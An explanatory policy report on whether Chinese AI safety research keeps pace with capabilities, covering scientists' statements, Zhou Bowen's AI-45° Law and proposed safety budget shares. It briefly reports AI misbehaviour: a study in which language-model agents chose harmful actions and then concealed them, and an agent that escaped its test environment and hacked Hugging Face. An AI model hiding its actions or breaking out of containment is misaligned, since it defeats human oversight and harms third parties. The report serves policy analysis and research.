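# Senior Chinese scientists on whether China's AI safety research keeps pace with capabilities

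## Who the scientists are and what their statements compare

Since 2023, several of China's most senior AI scientists and government advisers have spoken publicly about how research on AI safety compares with research on AI capabilities. Safety research is technical work to make AI systems reliable, controllable and aligned with what people intend, and to test them for severe dangers. Capabilities include both what the systems can do and the research that extends their abilities. Some of the scientists say safety lags, some want AI developers to reserve a fixed share of research spending for it, and some stress how much Chinese safety work has grown.

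Chinese safety research is probably not keeping pace with capabilities, though nobody has reliably measured the gap. Output is rising. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that tracks Chinese safety work and publishes the *State of AI Safety in China* reports, counted 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Frontier safety concerns severe dangers from the most advanced systems, such as loss of human control or help with weapons. But a count of safety papers alone cannot show whether safety research is catching up with capabilities, and the papers' funding is hard to trace. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 Chinese model releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish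 safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), although firms may test in private. Much of the evidence for a lag therefore comes from the judgment of people inside the field.

### Posts and interests

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and leads the College of AI at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told China Media Project that Yao is among the computer scientists the government listens to most. Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, is a policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the advisory body that published ethical norms for the science ministry in 2021, including a call to always keep AI under human control. Zhang Ya-Qin was president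 of the search company Baidu and then founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

In October 2023 Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Chinese and Western scientists issue joint statements at these meetings. The April 2026 meeting in London was the fifth, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi, who directs his own safety institute in Beijing, helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA's leaders credibly claim government support, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its exact relationship with the government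 unclear.

Zhou Bowen has a more direct stake because he directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that does a good deal of China's safety research, and arguments for more safety work also support its budget. He proposed the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and capability should rise together over the long run. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, as of 2026 he also chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, with a vice-chair from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

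Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed nonprofit that was early to build large language models in China. He signed the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause work on the largest models for six months. Karson Elmgren, who writes the newsletter Logogram and co-wrote the CnAISDA study with two others, judges that BAAI has not produced much safety research. Huang has no large safety programme to promote, and BAAI is itself a small example of safety research lagging behind capabilities. Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen. Concordia AI, the organisation that counts the papers, also hosted a safety forum in Shanghai in July 2024 in which Gao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou took part.

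Others have a financial interest in AI. Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research in China and dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells technology for safeguarding AI systems. Elmgren notes that this gives him a reason to stress safety. However, he was already worrying about uncontrollable neural networks before ChatGPT made the subject popular. Zhang Hongjiang is an investor, and Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, launched an AI company in 2023. Those two probably have the opposite incentive, since people who profit from the growth of AI companies gain little by telling the public that safety is behind. These interests don't make anyone's claims false, but they do mean that the same statement deserves more weight from some of these people than from others.

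Observers disagree about how much the government listens to these scientists. Singer and colleagues read a speech by Xi as a sign that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, Channing Lee concludes that the people who work on frontier risk appear to have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Both views could be right, because a scientist may influence a leader without controlling a budget.

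### Three comparisons under one phrase

"Safety lags behind" can answer three different questions, and a quotation cut from its context rarely shows which. An invented sentence for each makes the difference plain:

- **Chinese safety work against Chinese capabilities:** "For every safety researcher at a Chinese AI company, thirty colleagues work on making the models stronger."
- **Chinese safety work against Western safety work:** "Chinese groups publish half as many papers on loss of control as American and British groups do."
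- **Safety against capabilities worldwide:** "Everywhere, models are improving faster than anyone is learning to control them."

These comparisons can move in opposite directions. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that Chinese groups publish 100 safety papers one year and 200 the next, while their capabilities papers go from 2,000 to 6,000 and Western safety papers stay at 400. China's safety output would rise from a quarter of the West's to half, but fall from 5 papers per hundred Chinese capabilities papers to a little over 3. A speaker could truthfully say either that China is catching up with the West on safety or that its safety research is falling behind its capabilities research. China's extra hundred papers might hardly affect the worldwide comparison, which depends on whether methods of control improve as fast as the systems that need controlling.

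The scientists' actual statements are easy to confuse in this way. At the London meeting of IDAIS, they signed a text stating that "AI capabilities are outpacing the world's ability to prepare." That judgment is about the whole world and about preparation in a wide sense, including stronger defences for critical infrastructure and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It therefore gives little information about research and does not compare China with other countries. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) makes clear that the appeal for a larger safety share, which Yao and Xue signed in November 2023, was also global. The article then reports that safety research inside China was weakly funded, and that Chinese researchers, like American and European ones, were mostly studying present-day problems. A hurried reader could mistake these three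 claims, about the world, China and how countries compare, for one.

Some of the best-known remarks warn about the danger of AI but don't compare safety research with capabilities. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao said of the prospect of machines far more powerful than people that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He could hold this view regardless of how much of their budgets Chinese laboratories spent on safety.

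### What anquan covers

Translation can also cause confusion, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety, which concerns unintended harm, and security, which concerns deliberate harm. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Sixth Tone that it is sometimes unclear which meaning applies in policy documents and industry papers.

In official use, *anquan* often has a political sense as well. Singer and colleagues describe China's early AI rules as aimed at "content security", meaning keeping AI output within the limits the Communist Party sets for public information. The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out *anquan* assessments, which look mainly for politically sensitive content. This emphasis continued in September 2026, when the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six categories of AI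 risk. Lee points out that Chen began with political security, describing hostile forces that use fake video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) cites a July 2026 report which found that political requirements are increasingly part of the country's technical standards for generative AI.

If a company announced that it spends a tenth of its AI budget on *anquan*, outsiders couldn't tell from the percentage what the money was for. It might fund research on keeping advanced systems under control, or it might fund keyword filters, content moderators and protection against hackers, with nothing spent on frontier risks. Testing totals can be unclear in the same way. Some CnAISDA members run evaluations that range from whether a model's output harms China's national image to whether it would help someone make dangerous chemicals, and an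 outsider could learn very little about the chemical testing from a combined total.

Readers can also make the opposite error and dismiss real safety work because the English version uses the word "security". Huang and six co-authors published a paper in 2021 whose English title refers to countermeasures for the "Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". The risks they discuss are models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and machines that escape human control, all of which Western researchers would call safety risks. Zhou's working group at TC260 openly mixes the two senses. Its parent committee's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and guardrails as well as data security and personal information protection, and Zhou used the group's first meeting to ask for early attention to frontier risks.

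Ding argues in favour of the broad word that security measures can become building blocks for safety. His example is the registry of algorithms that China introduced in March 2022, which regulators could later apply to more advanced systems. This is plausible, but it concerns possible future uses. The only reliable way to interpret a claim about current spending or staff is to check which activities the speaker lists.

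### Speaking in public in China

All of these people work within limits on what they may say. The fullest discussion of how to interpret their statements is Elmgren's essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (Logogram, 2026), which covers Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo. Elmgren is a China researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and earlier worked at RAND and OpenAI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In his account, prudent speakers keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not settled on a position, experts have considerable freedom to speak, and their statements give some indication of what they think.

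Chinese scientists seem to have had fairly wide room to speak publicly about advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* finds no coherent state-led narrative about transformative AI in China. Some criticism is easier to voice than others. According to Lawfare, worries about lost jobs or scams can appear in public, especially when the speaker presents them as a matter of responsible governance. A call to invest more in safety fits that form well, but a call to build more slowly fits it badly, above all since September 2026, when the foreign ministry dismissed American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering". A Chinese scientist's silence about slowing down is therefore weak evidence of what he thinks about it. Praise for the growth of Chinese safety work is also weak evidence, because it carries no risk for the speaker. A remark that China's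 own safety research is inadequate is stronger evidence, because it flatters neither the government nor the speaker's colleagues.

A harsher reading is that the statements are a performance for foreigners, and that a country that takes them seriously will slow itself down for nothing. Some evidence supports this reading. CnAISDA made its debut at a summit in Paris, its main function is to represent China abroad, and it does not appear equipped to test Chinese models. Singer and colleagues think the government backs it mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions. IDAIS is by design a meeting with foreigners. In June 2025, the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a Congressional hearing that he suspected China was having "no parallel conversation" about the dangers of AI.

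Elmgren replies that most of his sources are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms. Many are speeches at events in China to exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. An effort to fool foreigners would have publicised the statements to them, but the main effect has been on Chinese opinion. The timing also supports him. Huang was writing in 2015 about machines that surpass the human brain, eight years before the first international AI safety summit gave anyone in Beijing a diplomatic reason to take up the subject.

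This refutes Mahnken's suspicion, at least as he put it, because the conversation does exist. It is weaker evidence about the scientists Elmgren left out. He picked three who had received less coverage in Western media than some others, and such speakers are the most likely to have talked mainly to a home audience. Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin have made many of their best-known statements alongside foreigners, though Yao has used equally strong words at conferences in China. Even a speech in Chinese to a Chinese audience can be a bid for funding or prestige. Elmgren grants that some experts probably take up safety to join "an ostensible global class of farsighted technical visionaries", and he thinks this is more likely the more recent and superficial their engagement is. By that test, Huang's decade of writing and the research Zhou's laboratory funds count in their favour.

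## Speeches, articles and interviews that compare safety with capabilities

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun put their names to one of the earliest statements that Chinese safety research trails Chinese AI development, and it is still the plainest. Senior scientists' remarks since then are mostly about the whole world or about how China compares with other countries, and several make no comparison.

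### The verdict of 2021

The statement comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, the paper on "security risks" that Huang wrote with Gao and five others. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. A journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put the paper online in June 2021 with the English title *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Gao and Huang are listed last among the authors. When Concordia AI catalogued Chinese safety papers for *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it assumed that the last two or three authors had probably guided the research. An advisory project of the academy paid for the work, so the likely readers were Chinese engineers and officials.

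Liu and colleagues wrote in their introduction that China has "a certain gap" with the international frontier in AGI safety. In the same sentence, they wrote that Chinese academia and industry mostly concentrate on developing AI and "rarely" pay attention to the value of making AGI safe or the need to do so. The first claim compares Chinese safety work with foreign safety work. The second is blunter and compares it with Chinese work on capabilities.

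The authors gave no count of papers, researchers or money to support either half of the comparison, so this is expert judgment. Their sources are consistent with it, though. They cited no Chinese technical work on how to control a machine cleverer than people, and relied instead on *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They took from it four ways of choosing an AI's motives and the idea of a "treacherous turn", the point at which a capable system stops obeying.

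Karson Elmgren thinks little of the paper as research. He points out in Logogram that the paper calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to give AGI human values, then says in the next paragraph that copying the evolution of those values would be extremely difficult. This hardly counts against the verdict, because if two of the country's leading AI scientists could help produce such a muddled paper on AGI safety, the subject was probably getting little attention in China. The bigger limitation is that the verdict dates from 2021, so it cannot describe the balance between safety and capabilities in 2026.

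### Warnings about the world, 2022 to 2024

Zhang Bo said at the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines were about as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." He was speaking about neural networks in general. In his view, control lags behind capabilities in every country because of how the technology works, not because one country has neglected it.

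Gao returned to the subject in the second half of 2023, this time without Huang. *人工智能前沿技术和高质量发展解析* (Gao, 2024) surveyed the state of AI for general Chinese readers, and a bulletin of political study material for teachers reprinted it that winter. Gao warned that AGI might threaten human survival. He also wrote that progress on large models had come mostly by trial and error, and that the international community still knew very little about how to build a safe AI system. He twice called for research on value alignment and on ways to control the risks of AGI.

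He did not repeat the 2021 verdict. The article lists six weak points of Chinese AI: basic theory and original algorithms, advanced chips and components, open-source platforms, good data, computing power, and top talent. Safety research is not among them. The closest he came to including it was a remark, under the first heading, that most of the main algorithms for building large models, including those for tuning and aligning them, came from the United States. He thought China was ahead on regulation and cited its July 2023 rules on generative AI as the first of their kind in the world.

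Gao was frank about other failings. He wrote, for instance, that China had a little over 230 of the world's most influential AI scholars, that America had more than 1,100, and that the gap was not shrinking. Caution in a text for political study therefore probably doesn't explain the omission. He may have come to think the gap in safety research had narrowed, or he may not have ranked it with chips and computing power. Either way, the article is not a second statement that Chinese safety research lags.

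Three other senior figures made the worldwide claim in May 2024. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan were among the 25 people who wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which appeared in the American journal *Science*, according to Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). The abstract states flatly that AI safety research is lagging. This compares safety research with capabilities, so it is more useful than a general warning of danger. But it covers all countries and doesn't show whether the three Chinese signatories thought China was doing better or worse than the rest.

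### Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law

Zhou Bowen presented the AI-45° Law in July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which has strong government backing and which the Chinese premier attended that year. Zhou illustrates the law with a graph that has capability, which he calls performance, on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. In Zhou's view, AI should follow the 45-degree line over the long run, so that each gain in capability comes with an equal gain in safety. Development may stray from the line for a while, but it should not stay below or above it for long.

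Zhou's law also treats a long stay above the line as a fault, because it holds back development and industrial use. Someone calling for safety to come first would not object to a system that was safer than its abilities required. The law is politically comfortable because it matches the official formula of giving equal weight to development and safety. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) recounts that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, praised the law at the 2025 conference as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

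The law states what ought to happen and makes no claim about where China, or anyone else, now stands on the graph. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025), from a service of China's state news agency, could suggest otherwise. It begins its account of the law with an "imbalance" and the claim that the international industry's investment in safety "has lagged far behind that in performance." Those are the reporter's words, written a year after the speech. The sentence the article quotes from Zhou is much milder: "AI technology development must balance growth and safety." Zhou probably does believe there is an imbalance, because Elmgren reports that he has often drawn attention to one. But "the international industry" is the reporter's phrase, and it leaves open whether Chinese companies are included.

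Nobody can yet test whether AI development is following the law, because neither axis has units. The angle depends on the ratio between the gain in safety and the gain in capability:

angle = arctan (gain in safety ÷ gain in capability)

The angle is 45 degrees only when the safety and capability gains are equal, which depends on how the tests are scored. In an invented example, a laboratory's models rise from 40 to 60 on a capability test and from 30 to 40 on a safety test marked out of 100. The safety gain is half the capability gain, so the angle is about 27 degrees. If the safety test were marked out of 200 instead, the same results would be a rise from 60 to 80, and the angle would be exactly 45 degrees.

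Even with agreed units, someone would still have to explain why one point of safety is enough for one point of capability, when a small gain in the ability to design pathogens might call for a very large gain in protection. The starting point also matters, because a laboratory that begins with 50 points of capability and 20 of safety, and adds ten of each every year, moves at 45 degrees but never closes the 30-point gap. And unless there is a limit on how long "short-term" lasts, a developer can call any shortfall temporary.

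Zhou and his colleagues went further in a paper called "Towards AI-45° Law". It sets out a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI" with three layers of safety technique, which is the closest thing they offer to a scale for the vertical axis. Elmgren's summary in Logogram gives the layers in order:

- **Approximate alignment** covers basic methods such as training a model on examples of good behaviour.
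- **Intervenable** techniques let people step in and correct a system more precisely.
- **Reflectable** techniques let a system examine its own actions and adjust them to the values its makers intended.

Elmgren doubts that the layers are in the right order. Machine unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, is in the bottom layer, while training on human feedback is one layer up, although the two often work in similar ways. He also objects that some entries, such as methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, are research goals rather than tools anyone can use today. If he is right, a developer could move up the layers without making its models any safer.

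A more testable version would list the protections required at each level of capability. Elmgren notes that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published a graph of dangerous capabilities against protective measures shortly before Zhou's speech, and he suspects it influenced Zhou. At the 2025 conference, Zhou moved in this direction by proposing five levels of AGI with matching safety standards. According to Concordia AI, a system at the fourth level would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, and Zhou said it should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities". These levels can't be used to calculate an angle, but an inspector could check whether a system had the required property if somebody first worked out how to test for it.

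Zhang Bo, who was not responding to Zhou, believes that intelligence and control conflict. He has said that if people want machines to become intelligent, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", and must allow them some freedom and initiative. On that view, safety and capability may not be able to keep improving together indefinitely, however much money goes into safety.

### Andrew Yao in Paris and Shanghai

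Yao's 2025 remarks are more favourable to China. In February he gave a keynote speech in Paris at the launch of CnAISDA, a network he helped build. He cited the growth of technical safety teams in China as part of growing global cooperation on safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

China's AI safety research has grown. Jeffrey Ding had told Sixth Tone a year earlier that China had made substantial progress on the risks of more powerful systems, partly because laboratories and researchers at leading universities had begun to work on them. In March 2025, for example, researchers from two of Yao's institutions helped to test how 12 leading language models behave as agents in emergencies such as wars and pandemics. They ran 14,400 simulated decisions and found that many models chose harmful actions unprompted and then tried to hide them.

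But Yao was comparing Chinese safety teams with their own past, not with the teams that build models, which may have grown faster. He was also speaking at an event meant to present Chinese safety work to foreigners, and an institute he leads is a founding member of CnAISDA. His remark is good evidence that China has more safety researchers than before, but it is no evidence of whether safety research is keeping pace with capabilities.

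Yao was in Shanghai that July for the World AI Conference, which had a Chinese and foreign audience. GMT8 Press' *Yao Qizhi* (2025), which uses the Chinese form of his name, quotes him as saying that "in recent years China has been closely following the international community" on the governance of AI safety. He cited the conference itself as evidence. His remark compares China with other countries, and it concerns governance, which includes laws, standards and diplomacy as well as research.

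"Closely following" is also weaker praise than it sounds, because it can mean coming second as easily as keeping pace. Gao said in 2023 that America led in large models and China followed closely, but that Chinese language models were still some way behind the best foreign ones. If Yao meant the phrase in the same way, he was conceding a small gap while praising the effort to close it.

Yao came closer to comparing safety with capabilities in an interview at the same conference, reported in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025). He said that AGI is arriving faster than people expected, while AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantees. Computer scientists can prove that a sorting program will put every possible list in order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about whether a large model will deceive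 its users. Yao won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, so this criticism falls within his speciality. It applies to American models as much as to Chinese ones.

Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, gave a reason why safety might fall behind in his speech at the conference. He said that faster deployment could give a company or country a temporary strategic advantage, but would probably weaken human oversight and make systems harder to explain. He, too, was talking about AI in general. His argument suggests that a country trying to catch up would be under particular pressure to deploy quickly, though he did not say this about China.

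### Huang Tiejun's doubt

Huang, who co-signed the 2021 verdict, has since said that he wants people to put as much into dealing with the risks as they put into their enthusiasm for development, though he doubted that this was realistic. Elmgren quotes the remark in Logogram without a date. Huang evidently thinks that work on risks gets less than development, since he would not otherwise call for equal investment or doubt that it could happen. He did not say how much less, or whether he meant China or everyone.

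He prefers to speed up safety research without slowing capabilities research. When an interviewer asked him in mid-2025 whether it was contradictory to push both, he answered that one shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build a stronger shield. He was playing on the Chinese word for "contradiction", which is literally "spear-shield". If capabilities research doesn't slow down, safety research has to grow faster than it does now just to stop the gap from widening.

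### Xue Lan and Zhang Hongjiang in 2026

Some of the strongest recent appeals for AI safety don't compare it with capabilities. In an interview excerpted in *Superintelligence development* (Jin, 2026), Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, explained to a *People's Daily* commentator why safety should be the top priority in developing superintelligence. This view concerns what developers should do first, and it would make sense however much they now spend on safety.

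Xue spoke to the same newspaper, the main organ of the Communist Party, in July 2026. He said that governance "tends to lag behind the technology" because governments have to make rules carefully while AI advances very quickly (translation by Pekingnology, 2026). He called loss of control the most worrying kind of risk and said that it had already begun to emerge. He also said that no other country is as proactive as China in guiding AI, and that China quickly brings in laws to deal with problems when they appear.

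The two claims are compatible, since the fastest regulator in the world could still be slower than the technology. But they are somewhat at odds with another point Xue made in the interview, that AI requires preparation because past experience is no guide to new problems. Passing a law soon after a problem appears is a quick reaction rather than preparation. The setting is also a reason for some caution, because the interviewer invited praise of Chinese leadership several times, and a Chinese government adviser could hardly have declined in that newspaper.

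Xue did not compare safety research with capabilities in the interview, for China or for the world. His clearest statement on that question is still the 2024 *Science* paper, which he signed with two dozen others. His remark about lagging governance is not evidence that Chinese safety research is behind, because it was about neither safety research nor China.

The investor Zhang Hongjiang, who founded BAAI, gave an interview to a Chinese financial news service at a forum in Singapore in September 2026. He warned that capabilities are growing at a frightening pace and that global investment in the systems needed to keep AI under control is far from adequate, according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*. He wanted developers to put more of their effort into testing whether models are reliable and secure, "rather than expanding the boundaries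 of model capabilities."

Zhang had been alarmed by an incident that July, in which an OpenAI agent broke out of its isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He found the episode more worrying because the model's designers had no malicious intent. He argued that nobody can count on individual countries or companies to restrain themselves, and that national interests "must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival."

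Zhang's call to move effort away from capabilities deserves more weight than most warnings, because it ran against both his interests as an investor and the foreign ministry's line that month. But he described a global shortfall, and he did not say in the interview whether Chinese developers neglect safety more than American ones do.

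## Calls to spend a fixed share of research money on safety

By May 2024, Zhang Hongjiang and several others had proposed figures for how much AI companies should devote to safety. Concordia AI found that the idea of a minimum share had been essentially absent from Chinese debate until then, and that its support came mainly from a small group of influential experts. Their figures ranged from a tenth to a third, but they were not all shares of the same thing.

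| Date | Who | Minimum for safety | Asked of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi and foreign co-authors | One third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets | Major technology companies and public funders |
| 31 October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang and foreign scientists (IDAIS, Oxford) | One third of AI R&D spending | Leading developers; governments "in at least the same proportion" |
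| Late November 2023 | Kai-Fu Lee | One fifth of researchers | AI companies |
| Late November 2023 | Zhang Ya-Qin | 10% of capital | AI companies |
| March 2024 | Yao, Xue, Huang Tiejun, Zeng, both Zhangs and others (IDAIS, Beijing) | One third of AI R&D budgets | Developers and government funders |
| 24 March 2024 | Zhang Ya-Qin | 10% of funds | Developers |
| By May 2024 | Zhang Hongjiang | Between 10% and 20% | Companies |
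| 6 June 2024 | Zhang Ya-Qin | 10% or more of investment in large models | Companies, national foundations and research institutes |

### The call for a third

The demand that a third of research money go to safety first appeared in "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the paper came out a week before Britain's AI safety summit. It was an early version of the *Science* paper of May 2024, which kept the figure. The fourth Chinese author, Gao Qiqi, works at a university of political science and law in Shanghai and is not the Gao Wen who gave the 2021 verdict.

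Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest reasons in the *Science* version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. They also argued that developers can't solve safety problems just by training bigger models with more computing power, and that the problems probably won't go away as systems improve. These are good reasons to spend more on safety than the world did then, but they don't explain why the share should be a third rather than a quarter or a half.

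The closest thing to an explanation of the one-third figure is a remark that it would be "comparable to" what companies and funders spend on capabilities. The two amounts would be equal only if another third went to capabilities and the rest to work that is neither. If everything outside safety counts as capabilities research, capabilities would still get twice as much money as safety. The third for safety also had to cover "ethical use", including work on bias, so the part left for keeping advanced systems under control could be much smaller.

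The first IDAIS statement followed a week later, and CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints it in English and Chinese. The statement's only argument for the funding is that making advanced AI safe enough will take "immense research progress". The Chinese text calls for a third of research funds to go to *anquan* research, a term that could also cover security, although the surrounding sentences are about alignment and human control. Sixth Tone wrote that Yao and Xue joined the global call in November 2023, but the paper and the statement both date from October, and Xue's name is only on the paper.

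Xue did sign the next statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which was agreed in Beijing. It repeats the demand for a third of research money to go to safety, and explains in half a sentence that the money would support the growth of the field. The organisers' list of names, on the page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, also includes people from companies that would have had to pay, such as Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, who signed in a personal capacity. Neither Gao Wen nor Zhou Bowen is on the list for Oxford or Beijing.

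A signature on a statement like this is weak evidence that the signer believes in the exact figure. The Beijing text is mostly about red lines that AI must never cross, with one sentence about funding near the end. Someone who cared about the red lines could easily have signed without agreeing with the figure.

### Smaller figures from Zhang Ya-Qin, Lee and Zhang Hongjiang

Zhang Ya-Qin's own record is the best reason for that caution. He signed a call for a third in October 2023, then asked for 10% in November. In March 2024 he signed another call for a third in Beijing, and two weeks later he told the China Development Forum that developers should give 10%, according to Yicai Global. He co-authored the *Science* paper in May, and in June he went back to asking for 10%.

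His two positions are compatible, because a company that spends a third on safety also meets a 10% minimum. But someone convinced that the problem required at least a third would be unlikely to keep asking for only 10%. Ten percent is probably his real proposal, or the most he thought companies would accept, and a third is probably a figure he was willing to support in a joint text.

He gave reasons for acting early but did not explain why he chose the number ten. At the forum he described three layers of risk. The first is errors and false information, while models remain in the virtual world. The danger grows when the software merges with robots, drones or the human brain, and grows again when economic, financial and military systems depend on it. Since he thought the risk was still manageable, this is an argument for building up research before the later risks arise.

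His June essay, *人工智能发展的一些观点* (Zhang Ya-Qin, 2024), gives the most detail about what the money is for. The 10% would pay for technical work, such as building models whose decisions people can explain, and for research on regulation and international cooperation. A company could therefore meet his target while spending less than 10% on technical safety research. The essay's 10% is a share of investment in large models, while the earlier news reports refer to "capital" and "funds".

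Lee proposed a fixed share of staff rather than money. Sixth Tone reported no reason for choosing a fifth. Earlier that year, OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence. Lee may have had that pledge in mind, but committing a fifth of staff is very different from committing a fifth of computing power.

Zhang Hongjiang's exact figure is uncertain. Concordia AI gives a single range of 10% to 20% for him, Lee and Zhang Ya-Qin, and doesn't specify whether Zhang Hongjiang meant staff or money. He and Zhang Ya-Qin spoke at the same forum in March 2024. Zhang Hongjiang called for more research on safety technology to keep AI from crossing red lines, according to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of his speech, but the summary gives no percentage.

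### What the shares would buy

To compare the proposals, suppose a developer has a research budget of 100 million yuan and spends 30 million on staff and 70 million on computing power.

- **A third of the budget** gives safety 33.3 million yuan and leaves 66.7 million, or one yuan on safety for every two on other research.
- **Ten percent of the budget** gives safety 10 million and leaves 90 million, which is one yuan for every nine.
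- **A fifth of the researchers**, on average pay and with no computing power, costs 6 million. That is only 6% of the money, or one yuan for nearly every sixteen.

Lee's fifth could therefore be worth less than Zhang Ya-Qin's tenth, depending on how much computing power the safety staff get. If they also got 4 million yuan's worth, just under 6% of all the computing power, they would have 10% of the whole budget. To reach a third of the budget, they would need about 39% of the computing power.

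Spending a third of the budget on safety would also disrupt a company far more than spending 10%. Suppose the same developer now spends 3 million on safety and refuses to cut the other 97 million. It would have to add about 8 million to its budget to reach 10%, and more than 45 million to reach a third. A company that couldn't raise that much would have to take money from capabilities research, and the proposals don't say whether that was a goal.

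Once a company has reached its target, a fixed share keeps the ratio between safety and other research constant, while the difference in money grows with the budget:

difference = (1 − 2 × safety share) × budget

If safety gets 10% of a research budget of 100 million yuan, other research gets 80 million yuan more than safety does. If the budget grows tenfold, the difference grows to 800 million, though the ratio is still one to nine. If safety gets a third, the same budget growth raises the difference from about 33 million to 333 million.

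That isn't necessarily a failure, because safety research also gets ten times as much money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, illustrates this with an economic model of an AI laboratory whose computing power doubles every six months. A constant 5% share then provides twice as much computing power for safety after six months. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly the danger grows and how far behind safety was at the start. A fixed share makes safety spending grow as fast as the total research budget, but that doesn't guarantee equal progress, which is what Zhou's AI-45° Law is about.

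Gan's model also gives a reason to spend more at the beginning. Safety knowledge in the model reduces every later danger, so what a laboratory learns early protects it for longer. When the extra computing power for safety is taken from customers, it is generally better in the model to use more of it early. None of the Chinese proposals includes such a timetable.

### From "spend more" to "China lags"

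Most of these proposals address developers or governments everywhere, so they imply a worldwide shortfall and not a specifically Chinese one.

The calls are still some evidence about China. They include no exception for Chinese companies, and several of the scientists who made them were in a good position to know whether one was deserved. Zhang Ya-Qin's June essay comes closest to a complaint about China, because he wrote it in Chinese and included national foundations among those who should pay. He would have had little reason to include them if he thought Chinese funders already gave 10%. But he didn't say how much they gave, and the essay also calls for cooperation between countries.

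At the forum in March 2024, Xue spoke specifically about China. Yicai Global reported him as saying that China could strengthen research and development in AI "security", most likely a translation of *anquan*, to reduce the risks. He gave no figure. Together, the calls modestly support the view that Chinese safety research trails Chinese capabilities, but they don't show how China compares with the West.

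### Objections to a quota

A spending rule needs a definition of safety research, which is hard to write. Gan notes that telling safety research from capabilities research is harder than measuring computing power, and that genuine safety work can make models more capable. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier to control and easier to sell.

One reply is that scientists have already agreed on lists of what counts as safety research. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), whose planning committee included Xue, sorts this research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening once systems are in use. An auditor could start from such a list. But the second category includes designing and building the system, and an accountant could stretch it to cover a lot of ordinary engineering.

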